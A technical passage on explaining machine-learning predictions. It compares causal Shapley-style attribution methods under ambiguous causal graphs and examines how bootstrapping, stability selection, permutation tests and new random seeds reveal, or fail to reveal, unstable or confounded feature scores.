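Data can determine the direction of some arrows in a causal graph. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) cites Verma and Pearl's 1990 result that two graphs without cycles imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes have no direct link. Graphs that agree in both respects form a *Markov equivalence class*.

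A collider needs three variables, so with only x₁ and x₂, both directions of the arrow belong to the same equivalence class. With three variables in a row, a chain in either direction and a fork from the middle variable are equivalent, but a collider is not equivalent to them. An algorithm with data on all three variables could therefore orient the arrows in breakfast → glucose ← diabetes.

The algorithm has to assume that no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones, and that no independence arises because two effects cancel exactly. The first assumption excludes the third-variable graph in the table before the search begins. Both are assumptions about causes, so some causal knowledge still has to come from outside the data. The algorithm's result therefore need not contradict Martin and Haufe, who argue that the data can't reveal breakfast's role.

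### The model or the data

Researchers disagree about whether an attribution should take such graphs into account. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in 2020 that it shouldn't if the aim is to explain the algorithm. As Heskes and colleagues describe it, this argument distinguishes a feature in the world from the number entered into the model. Changing the season in a data file doesn't change the temperature recorded next to it. Intervening on one input therefore leaves the others unchanged, and the causal formula reduces to the marginal one. On this view, x₁ should score 0 in the worked example because the model ignores it.

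Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values miss root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other features. Their main example is a tree-based model of daily bicycle rentals, where they assume that the date influences the season and the season influences the weather. They compared two days in 2012 with a temperature of about 13 °C, October 10 and December 3, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explained both predictions similarly, mostly by temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season, and causal values gave credit to both season and temperature.

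They defend this with a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. This argument concerns which explanations people find natural, and they acknowledge that user studies still have to test it.

Frye and colleagues also want attributions to respect real-world causes, but they do this by restricting the orders. They condition on observed values so the model never processes unrealistic combinations of features. However, this version can't distinguish a hidden confounder from mutual influence, as the last two rows of the table show.

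For Chen and colleagues, the choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data" depends on the application. They used the conditional version for the second, without a graph. In the worked example, this version gives x₁ a score of 0.8 even if x₁ has no influence on x₂. So a method can reflect the correlations in the data but not the process that produced them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the two-way distinction and calculates both versions for four prediction tasks with US census data.

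None of these versions shows whether a feature affects the outcome itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, point out that causal Shapley values measure effects on the model's prediction, while a related method, do-Shapley values, replaces the prediction with the outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

In the diabetes example, glucose has a nonzero causal Shapley value, but its do-Shapley value is zero because glucose is an effect of the disease. Despite its name, a nonzero causal Shapley value is not evidence that a feature causes the outcome.

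Much of the disagreement goes away once readers specify which change they mean. An auditor who wants to know how the model responds to an edited input needs marginal values, which don't require a graph. A graph is needed to predict how the model's output would respond to a planned change in the world, because other features will change as well.

### Learning the graph from data

Most analysts don't have a complete graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, presented a method in September 2025 that estimates one from the data. It has four steps:

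1. Run the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent given some set of the others. It then orients the colliders and any arrows that follow from them, and leaves the remaining links without a direction.
2. Estimate the strength of each link with a method called IDA, which uses regression. If the direction of a link is open, IDA gives several possible effects, and Causal SHAP takes their mean.
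3. Multiply the strengths along each path from a feature to the target and add up the paths. This gives the feature's total effect W.
4. Calculate causal Shapley values with the estimated graph, multiply each by the feature's share of all effects, |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|, and rescale the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Taking the mean in the second step hides the ambiguity. In the worked example, the effect of x₁ on x₂ is 0.8 if the edge runs from x₁ to x₂ and 0 if it runs the other way, so the mean of 0.4 is wrong for both graphs.

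Ng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, in which lung cancer risk equals 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress + noise and coffee consumption equals 2 × smoking + stress + noise. Coffee consumption correlates with risk but doesn't affect it. As a reference, they applied ordinary SHAP to smoking and stress without coffee. Kernel SHAP, shown in the table, is a common approximation that treats features as independent.

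| Feature | Reference | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Coffee | none | 0 | 1.95 |

Coffee scores zero because of the fourth step. A feature with no path to the target has W = 0, so its score is zero even if the model relies on that feature alone. Kernel SHAP's 1.95 suggests that this model did use coffee, in which case an auditor relying on Causal SHAP would miss it. The reference has the same bias because it leaves coffee out from the start.

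The method also assumes that at least one feature causes the target. In the diabetes example, neither breakfast nor glucose has a path to diabetes, so every W is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The same would happen with any diagnosis based only on symptoms or on the pixels of an X-ray.

The PC algorithm recovered the true graph in both simulations, so they don't show what happens when the graph is wrong. A wrong graph is more likely in the tests on real data. One dataset had 31 features, and therefore 465 possible links, but only 294 training patients, some with irritable bowel syndrome. The other, on colorectal cancer, had 21 features and 18,321 training cases.

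Nobody knows the true graph for these data, so Ng and colleagues used an insertion test, which adds features in order of their scores and measures how well the model predicts. Causal SHAP had the highest AUROC on both datasets, 0.8594 and 0.6271. The runners-up, which did not use a causal graph, had 0.8589 and 0.6263. The standard deviations over five random seeds were more than 18 times larger than these differences, so the results are no evidence that the learned graph helped. The insertion test also favors features that help the model predict, whether or not they are causes, so a hospital tag could do very well on it.

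Two other methods given graph information from the same algorithms did worse than ordinary SHAP on the bowel data, with AUROCs of 0.827 and 0.823 compared with 0.853. Ng and colleagues conclude that Causal SHAP makes better use of causal information. But the results don't rule out that the graph was wrong, or that the test penalizes methods that credit indirect causes.

### Scoring arrows instead of features

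Sun and colleagues assume that the graph is known and ask how to divide the credit. Their method, DAG-SHAP (June 2026), reveals arrows one at a time, including the arrows from the features to the model's output Y. Revealing an arrow fixes the value that passes along it and leaves the feature's other arrows unchanged. The method must reveal the arrows into a feature before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

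In one of their examples, the output is X₁ × X₂, and X₂ is X₁ times a random number between 0 and 1. Both features are 1 in the case being explained and 0 at the baseline. The arrows have three valid orders, and the table shows how much each arrow adds to the output.

| Order of the arrows | X₁ → X₂ | X₁ → Y | X₂ → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂, X₁ → Y, X₂ → Y | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| X₁ → X₂, X₂ → Y, X₁ → Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |
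| X₁ → Y, X₁ → X₂, X₂ → Y | ½ | 0 | ½ |

In the first row, revealing X₁ → X₂ raises the average of X₂ to ½, but the output stays at 0 because it still receives the baseline value of X₁. Revealing X₁ → Y then raises the output to ½, and revealing X₂ → Y raises it to 1. On average, X₁ gets 2/3 and X₂ gets 1/3, whereas asymmetric values give each ½. The difference comes from the second row, where the direct arrow from X₁ comes last and gets credit for its interaction with X₂.

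Sun and colleagues think it is obvious that X₁ should get more credit. They also reject the ordinary causal version because it sometimes sets an effect before its cause. Heskes and colleagues see this as averaging over two legitimate scenarios, so two analysts who agree on the graph can still disagree about the scores. In the worked example with x₁ → x₂, DAG-SHAP gives 1.6 and −0.6, like the asymmetric version, while the causal values are 0.8 and 0.2.

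They tested DAG-SHAP on simulated data, on census records with a model of whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and on a labour-market dataset with IQ, education and years in the current job. To get reference scores, they split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies and added them up. These are the average absolute errors for neural networks:

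| Method | Simulation | Census | Labour market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP was also closest to the reference for a tree-based model. But the reference uses the same assumed graph and, like DAG-SHAP, treats each arrow separately. If an arrow in the census graph points the wrong way, both are wrong in the same way, and the measured error can stay small. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm approximates its own definition of fair credit well, but it doesn't test the graph. Sun and colleagues report no experiment with an incorrect graph.

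### What a wrong graph does

In the worked example, reversing the arrow from x₁ to x₂ changes the causal score of x₁ from 0.8 to 0, and its asymmetric and DAG-SHAP scores from 1.6 to 0. The size of the error depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the causal score would change only from 0.1 to 0.

Heskes and colleagues studied a milder mistake, adding an arrow that has no effect. Their model outputs 1 if two coin flips differ and 0 otherwise, so the average output is ½. Knowing one flip leaves the expected output at ½, and knowing the second determines the output. When the flips differ, the output is ½ above average, and averaging over both orders gives each flip ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow from the first flip to the second, although the flips are independent, the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½, while the causal scores remain at ¼ each.

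Their formulas also cover reversed arrows. Suppose the first flip influences the second so that they agree 60% of the time, and both come up 0. The causal scores are −0.25 for the first flip and −0.15 for the second. Reversing the arrow swaps them, which changes each by 0.10. The asymmetric scores are 0 and −0.40, so reversing the arrow changes each by 0.40. This supports Heskes and colleagues' claim that averaging over both orders makes the scores less sensitive to a wrong graph, although a wrong graph can still change them.

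A method can also learn the strength of each assumed arrow from the data. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends Integrated Gradients this way by training a second model to predict each feature from its assumed causes, then passing part of the feature's credit back to those causes.

In principle, the second model can learn that a false arrow has almost no effect, but only if the two features are nearly independent given the other assumed causes. If a hidden variable causes both x₁ and x₂, the second model will learn a strong effect of 0.8 for a false arrow from x₁ to x₂, and the score of x₁ will rise from 0 to 1.6. False arrows are therefore most harmful where a confounder makes them look plausible.

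An approximate causal graph can still be useful. Michiels and colleagues used one, showing which genes regulate which, to analyse cells that had received interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. Their method ranked the regulators behind the response higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients did. This is modest evidence, because their reference for the true regulators was also approximate.

There is little evidence on how sensitive do-Shapley values are to a wrong causal graph. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists this sensitivity among its limitations, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) suggests it for future work.

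### Reporting scores for a set of graphs

The data are often consistent with several graphs, so an analyst could calculate the scores under each plausible one. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* takes a similar approach to recourse, which is advice on what people could change to get a different decision from a model. An algorithm estimates an equivalence class of graphs, and every graph in the class is listed as a candidate. Ng and colleagues mention combining several graphs as future work for Causal SHAP.

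For attributions, the analyst would keep the model and the input fixed, rule out graphs with arrows that contradict known facts (temperature can't change the season), and calculate the scores for each remaining graph. The graphs should include some with hidden confounders, which an equivalence class usually leaves out. The range of scores is more informative than their average. In the worked example, the causal score is between 0 and 0.8 for x₁ and between 0.2 and 1 for x₂. Under all four graphs, x₂ raised the prediction, but x₁ did not matter more than x₂ under all of them. With asymmetric values, even the sign of x₂'s score depends on the graph.

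The number of graphs can be a problem. If every pair of features is linked and no link's direction is known, each ordering of the features gives a different graph in the same class. The seven features in Heskes and colleagues' bicycle model would have 5,040 orderings. They assume that the date comes first, then the two seasonal variables, then the four weather variables, which leaves 2 × 24 = 48 orderings.

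Calculating the scores takes much longer than finding the graph. For the bowel data, the scores took Ng and colleagues 366 seconds, while the PC algorithm and IDA together took less than two. At that speed, scoring 48 graphs would take almost five hours.

Heskes and colleagues' method offers an approximation that takes less work. It does not order the features within a group, so the user only has to specify whether their dependence comes from a hidden confounder or from mutual influence. The bicycle model has two groups with more than one feature, so there are four combinations to calculate. Heskes and colleagues chose confounding for the seasonal variables and mutual influence for the weather, and said they had no idea how to represent the relations among the weather variables. Scores for the other three combinations would have shown how much this choice mattered.

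A narrow range of scores across the candidate graphs is reassuring only if one of those graphs is the true one. It also doesn't show that a feature affects the outcome, because every score in the range still describes the model's prediction. Data from several environments can sometimes rule out more graphs, but the analyst then has to defend the assumptions used to rule them out too.

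## Bootstrap samples and random seeds: what resampling can and cannot show

Few analysts have data from several hospitals or a causal graph they would defend. A more common check is to repeat the analysis on resampled data or with new random seeds and see whether the scores stay the same. The scores often change. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, trained three cancer classifiers on the same gene-expression data, each with a different training-test split. All three classified their test cases perfectly, but the genes with the highest SHAP values differed between models. A laboratory that used one of these models to choose genes for follow-up experiments might have chosen different genes if it had split the data differently.

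### Four ways to repeat an analysis

Bootstrapping an attribution takes four steps:

1. From a dataset of n cases, draw n cases at random with replacement. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Train a new model on the redrawn sample.
3. Compute the attributions on the cases left out of the sample.
4. Repeat this many times and look at the spread of each feature's scores. The middle 95% gives an approximate 95% interval.

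The spread of a feature's attribution score across models trained on different bootstrap samples estimates how much the score would vary if someone collected another dataset of the same size from the same population and trained a new model on it.

Xiang and colleagues combine the runs into one number per feature, (1 − P₀)·m²/s, where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, m is its median score in the other runs, and s is the standard deviation. In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten features were informative about the outcome. Eight of the ten ranked in the top 12 with 1,000 bootstrap runs, and also with ten runs. In a single run, five ranked in the top 12, and the most informative feature scored zero. That run was probably unlucky, since that feature never scored zero in the 1,000 bootstrap runs.

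Retraining with new seeds keeps the data fixed and changes only the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights. It shows how much the attributions depend on those choices, but some training procedures make no random choices. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads note in *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) that XGBoost, a popular method that builds a sequence of decision trees, is deterministic if every tree may use all rows and columns. Fifty seeds then produce 50 identical models, and their agreement is no evidence that the attributions would be similar on new data.

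Stability selection works with yes-or-no decisions about features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw a random half of the cases, apply a selection method such as LASSO and note which features it keeps. After B repetitions, the selection frequency of feature k is

πₖ = (1/B) · Σ_b 1[k ∈ S_b]

where S_b is the set of features kept in run b, and the bracket counts 1 if k belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The analyst accepts features whose frequency reaches a threshold τ, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) considers 100 runs enough in most situations. A frequency of 0.7 then has a standard error of about 0.05.

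Under certain assumptions, mainly that the irrelevant features are interchangeable, the method also limits the expected number of false selections. The limit is q²/((2τ − 1)·p), where p is the number of features, q is the average number selected per run, and τ is the threshold. With 1,000 features, 20 selected per run, and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 0.5. But the limit is only useful if each run selects few features. In *RobustModelMaker*, Barnard (2026) counts a feature as selected if its importance is above the median, and uses a threshold of 0.7. Half of the features are then selected in every run, so with 100 features the formula gives a limit of 62.5. Barnard doesn't claim the limit for this version.

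Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a vitamin-producing bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so that the shuffled ones carried no information about vitamin production. LASSO tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly, and all six did when they also randomized LASSO itself. They had chosen the six from the genes most associated with vitamin production, so the experiment shows that the method can find associations but doesn't test whether it can find causes.

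A permutation test of importance compares a feature's importance score with the scores it gets when there is nothing to learn. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model and recomputes the score. If few shuffled runs reach the original score, chance is an unlikely explanation for it. This procedure tests a feature, whereas the shuffled-label networks discussed earlier were used to test an attribution method. Barnard describes a variant called Boruta, which adds a shuffled copy of every feature to the data, trains a random forest on everything and keeps the features that repeatedly score higher than the highest-scoring shuffled copy. Permutation importance is a different method that shuffles a feature's values without retraining the model.

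### A confounder survives every redraw

All these methods draw on cases from one population. Let θ be the quantity the reader cares about, such as the effect of a feature in the world, and let θ_P be the score that the method would give with unlimited data from the population. The error then has two parts:

estimate − θ = (estimate − θ_P) + (θ_P − θ)

The bootstrap measures sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Resampling the same data cannot reveal systematic error, which stays the same however many cases there are.

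In the two-feature example with r = 0.8, the suppressor x₂ has a weight of −0.59, although it carries no information about y on its own. The table shows how the 95% interval for this weight depends on the number of cases. The last column shows this for the hospital tag, assuming half of the X-rays come from each hospital and the tag always identifies the hospital. Pneumonia labels are then 33 percentage points more common among X-rays with the Mount Sinai tag. Both columns use standard formulas, and a bootstrap would give approximately the same intervals.

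| Cases | Weight of the suppressor | Difference in pneumonia rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.71 to −0.47 | 19.5 to 46.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.63 to −0.55 | 28.7 to 37.3 |
| 100,000 | −0.592 to −0.584 | 32.6 to 33.4 |

None of the intervals comes near zero, and more data only narrows them. This can make a reader more confident that x₂ affects y, or that the tag affects the lungs, but both conclusions are as wrong with 100,000 cases as with 100.

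The other methods don't help either. With 1,000 cases, LASSO with a mild penalty would keep x₂ in practically every half-sample. This wouldn't count as a false selection, because Meinshausen and Bühlmann call a feature relevant if its true weight is not zero. In a permutation test, shuffling y gives x₂ weights around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so its weight of −0.59 is about 15 standard deviations from zero. That rules out the hypothesis that y is unrelated to the features taken together, but it doesn't show that x₂ is related to y on its own.

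Scoring features by their correlation with y would expose the suppressor, x₂. With 1,000 cases, the interval for its correlation is about −0.06 to 0.06, which correctly includes zero. The tag's interval would still exclude zero, because its association with the label is real in the pooled data.

An analyst with data from many hospitals could resample whole hospitals instead of patients. An association that differs between hospitals would then vary from sample to sample. But with only two hospitals, as in the pneumonia study, half of the bootstrap samples would contain a single hospital, so every X-ray in them would have the same tag.

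The bootstrap is more useful when the estimate targets the right quantity. *FADO* (2026) presents a method for estimating the causal effects of features and tests it on data for which the true effects are known. Estimates with a wider bootstrap spread tended to have larger errors (rank correlation between 0.65 and 0.90). Leaving out the most uncertain features sharply reduced the average error, while leaving out random ones did not. However, the confidence intervals were not calibrated, so a 95% interval did not contain the true effect 95% of the time.

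### True causes that trade places

Resampling can also make real causes look unreliable. Suppose y = 1.05·x₁ + 0.95·x₂ + noise, where both features cause y and have a correlation of 0.99. The features and the noise each have a variance of 1. The difference between the two estimated weights then has a variance of 2/(n·(1 − 0.99)), so its standard deviation with 1,000 cases is 0.45. The true difference is only 0.1, so the weaker cause gets the larger estimated weight in about 41% of samples.

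Two teams with 1,000 cases each would therefore disagree about the ranking almost half the time, though they would agree closely on the sum of the weights, which has a standard deviation of only 0.03. More data does help in this case, as only about 1% of samples reverse the order with 100,000 cases.

LASSO often keeps one of two such features and drops the other. If each survives in about half the runs, both fall below a threshold of 0.7, so stability selection could discard two real causes and keep a suppressor. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that one can instead count how often at least one feature from a group survives. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that the procedure depends on the quality of the rankings behind it.

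Caraker and colleagues turn the problem of unstable rankings into a theorem about three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it always puts the feature with the higher attribution in that model first.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of features. (This is not the completeness axiom discussed earlier.)

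If training can produce two models in which the relative importance of two features is reversed, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with software, but they call it deliberately simple, and it depends mostly on its premise. They argue that the premise holds when two correlated features play symmetrical roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference for either. Each order is then equally likely. Real features are rarely exactly equal, so in practice the result depends on how similar their effects are. The table shows how often, in percent, the ranking of two features flipped in their simulations.

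| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |

The individual figures are somewhat uncertain. In a second simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the ranking never flipped when the effects differed by 0.2 or more, which contradicts the third row. But the general pattern fits the linear example. The abstract's claim that ranking collinear features "reduces to a coin flip" is true only if their effects are also similar.

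### 435 pairs of tumour measurements

The main test on real data used 569 breast tumour samples with 30 measurements each, giving 435 pairs of features. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models and called a pair unstable if its ranking flipped more than 10% of the time. By this standard, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. In another comparison, they report 180 unstable pairs (41%) for SHAP and 396 (91%) for permutation importance, but don't state how many models they used.

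"Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which describe the largest cell nuclei in a sample, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order by importance flipped 48% of the time. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order flipped only 2% of the time.

Each of the 50 models had its own split into training and test cases. When only the seed changed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. Caraker and colleagues attribute the drop of 60 to the different test sets, but the training sets had also differed.

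In a separate comparison, they fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the cases. Changing the data made 45 pairs unstable, compared with 67 when they changed the seed. They describe the instability from new data as "comparable or greater", although two of their three measures show less instability from new data than from new seeds. However, 80% samples overlap so much that they understate the effect of new data. For a simple average, the spread across samples that contain a share f of the cases is √((1 − f)/f) times the average's standard error on the full dataset. This factor is 1 for half-samples, which is why they resemble the bootstrap, but only 0.5 for 80% samples.

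The paper also surveys 77 public datasets, with 20 models for each. At least one correlated pair was unstable in 68% of all the datasets and in 93% of those with 20 or more features. The 93% figure is less alarming given that a dataset with many features has hundreds of pairs and counts as unstable if only one of them is.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the SHAP values of many models and report a tie if the averages are too close. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25 models. It had to be zero with averages of 50, because they had trained only 50 models and could form only one such average. A second set of 50 might have produced a different order.

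Averaging attribution scores over models is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features models of this kind tend to use. But a bank that has to explain why its model rejected an applicant needs the scores for that model, even if another seed would have led to different ones.

### Accurate models with unstable explanations

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) examined how often explanations for tabular data are unstable in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* For classification and regression, they compared 14 ways of scoring features, from LASSO weights to Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. They split each dataset into training and test cases 100 times, retrained the models on each split and compared the resulting feature rankings.

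One of their measures is the average overlap of the top k features in two runs:

AO = (1/k) · Σ_d |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, for d from 1 to k

A_d and B_d are the sets of the d highest-ranked features in each run. If one run ranks perimeter first, area second and texture third, and another ranks area first, perimeter second and texture third, the overlap is 0 for the top feature and 1 for the top two and the top three, for an average of 0.67.

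Stability was low overall, even on datasets where the models were accurate, and the rankings varied more than the predictions. On one DNA dataset, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9, while all other methods scored below 0.3. Methods with similar accuracy on the same data often differed widely in stability.

Some of this instability may be harmless. In the example above, swapping two near-duplicates lowers the score by a third, although both lists lead to much the same conclusion about the tumour. Average overlap can't be used to distinguish such swaps from a change to unrelated features.

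Gan and colleagues also tested whether more accurate models have more stable explanations. Within a dataset, the relation was statistically significant in only two cases, and it was never significant across datasets for individual methods. With about a dozen datasets per task, this is weak evidence that there is no relation, but it shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

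They study stability, which they call a prerequisite for reliability, because the true importance of features is rarely known. This requirement is reasonable for groups of features but too strict for single features, since a cause can fail the test when another cause is nearly identical to it.

### How training settings change explanations

Retraining comparisons have the same problem. Two networks trained on different labels or data may produce different heatmaps simply because any two networks do. Training settings can also affect the heatmaps.

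Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, analysed 30,000 small image classifiers that other researchers had trained with randomly chosen settings, such as the optimizer and the activation function. They treated each setting like a treatment in a medical trial and measured its effect on two outcomes for the same image, the prediction and the saliency map. To compare two outcomes a and b, they used the distance

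k(a, a) − 2·k(a, b) + k(b, b), with k(a, b) = exp(−γ·‖a − b‖²)

The measure is 0 for identical outcomes and approaches 2 for very different ones. The researchers then checked whether the settings that changed the predictions most also changed the maps most. For reference, they included a dummy explanation that repeats the prediction, so it correlates perfectly with the effect on predictions.

A setting can affect a map by changing the prediction or more directly. To separate these effects, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed the maps for the shuffled predictions and repeated the analysis. The drop in correlation roughly measures how much of the setting's effect on the map came through the prediction.

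For gradients and Integrated Gradients, the effects on maps and predictions were more strongly correlated in more accurate networks, but the correlation was only moderate. For SmoothGrad and GradCAM, most of the influence did not pass through the prediction. By this measure, the gap between the real methods and the dummy was widest for the most accurate networks.

Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because people are most likely to deploy accurate models. But their reference is a questionable standard. Two accurate pneumonia detectors may make the same prediction for an X-ray, one based on the lungs and the other on the tag. Correct attributions should then differ even though the predictions don't. This problem is most likely to matter for accurate networks, since they agree on most images.

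All 30,000 networks also used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show whether changing the optimizer alters a map more than changing the seed would. Its results still give experimenters a good reason to use the same settings in every condition they compare.

### A comparison with five seeds per condition

A simple design for the hospital tag could look like this:

1. Train five networks on X-rays in which the tag predicts pneumonia and five on X-rays in which it doesn't. Give each network a new seed and a redrawn training set, but keep all other settings the same.
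2. Swap the tags on some test images and record how much each network's output changes.
3. Calculate the tag's share of the total attribution on the same test images for all ten networks. Average over the images, so that each network contributes one number.
4. Compare the difference between the two groups with the differences that result from every other way of dividing the ten networks into two groups of five.

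Suppose the tag's share is 26, 29, 31, 33 and 36% in the first group and 20, 22, 24, 27 and 32% in the second. The averages are 31% and 25%. There are 252 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five, and 18 of them give a difference of at least six points in either direction. The p-value is 18/252, or about 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. An experimenter who had trained only one network per group would have had a 16% chance of finding a difference in the wrong direction.

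With three networks per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six networks into two groups, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. Getting below 0.05 requires at least four per condition. Five are usually enough to detect a difference twice as large as the standard deviation between seeds, but detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 17. More test images make each network's result more precise, but they don't replace additional networks, which was the problem with the p-values in the watermark experiment.

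Variation between seeds can reflect real differences between the networks. One of the first five networks may have learned to ignore the tag, in which case a low score for the tag is correct. The second step of the design can show whether this happened. It also allows a test within each group, since networks that react more strongly to a swapped tag should have higher scores for it.

### Costs and errors caught

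| Check | Cost | Data needed | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | one training run per seed | the original data | conclusions that hold for only one trained model |
| Bootstrap or stability selection | ten to 1,000 training runs | the original data | scores that depend on which cases are in the sample |
| Permutation test | 100 or more training runs | the original data | scores that could arise without any relation to the outcome |
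| Different training task | several training runs per task | inputs with two unrelated labels | maps that don't respond to what the model relies on |
| Different training distribution | several training runs per version | data that the experimenter can edit or rebalance | high scores that come from the look of a feature |
| Several environments | tests at each site, sometimes retraining | cases and outcomes from each site | associations that change from site to site |
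| Different causal graph | no retraining, but new scores for each graph | one model and several plausible graphs | causal readings that depend on an uncertain arrow |

For large models, even ten training runs may be too many. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that calculates an interval for each SHAP value without retraining the model. The paper evaluates these intervals by checking whether they are wider for features whose scores vary more under the bootstrap. By that standard, a narrow interval for a confounder would count as a success if the confounder's score varied little under the bootstrap.
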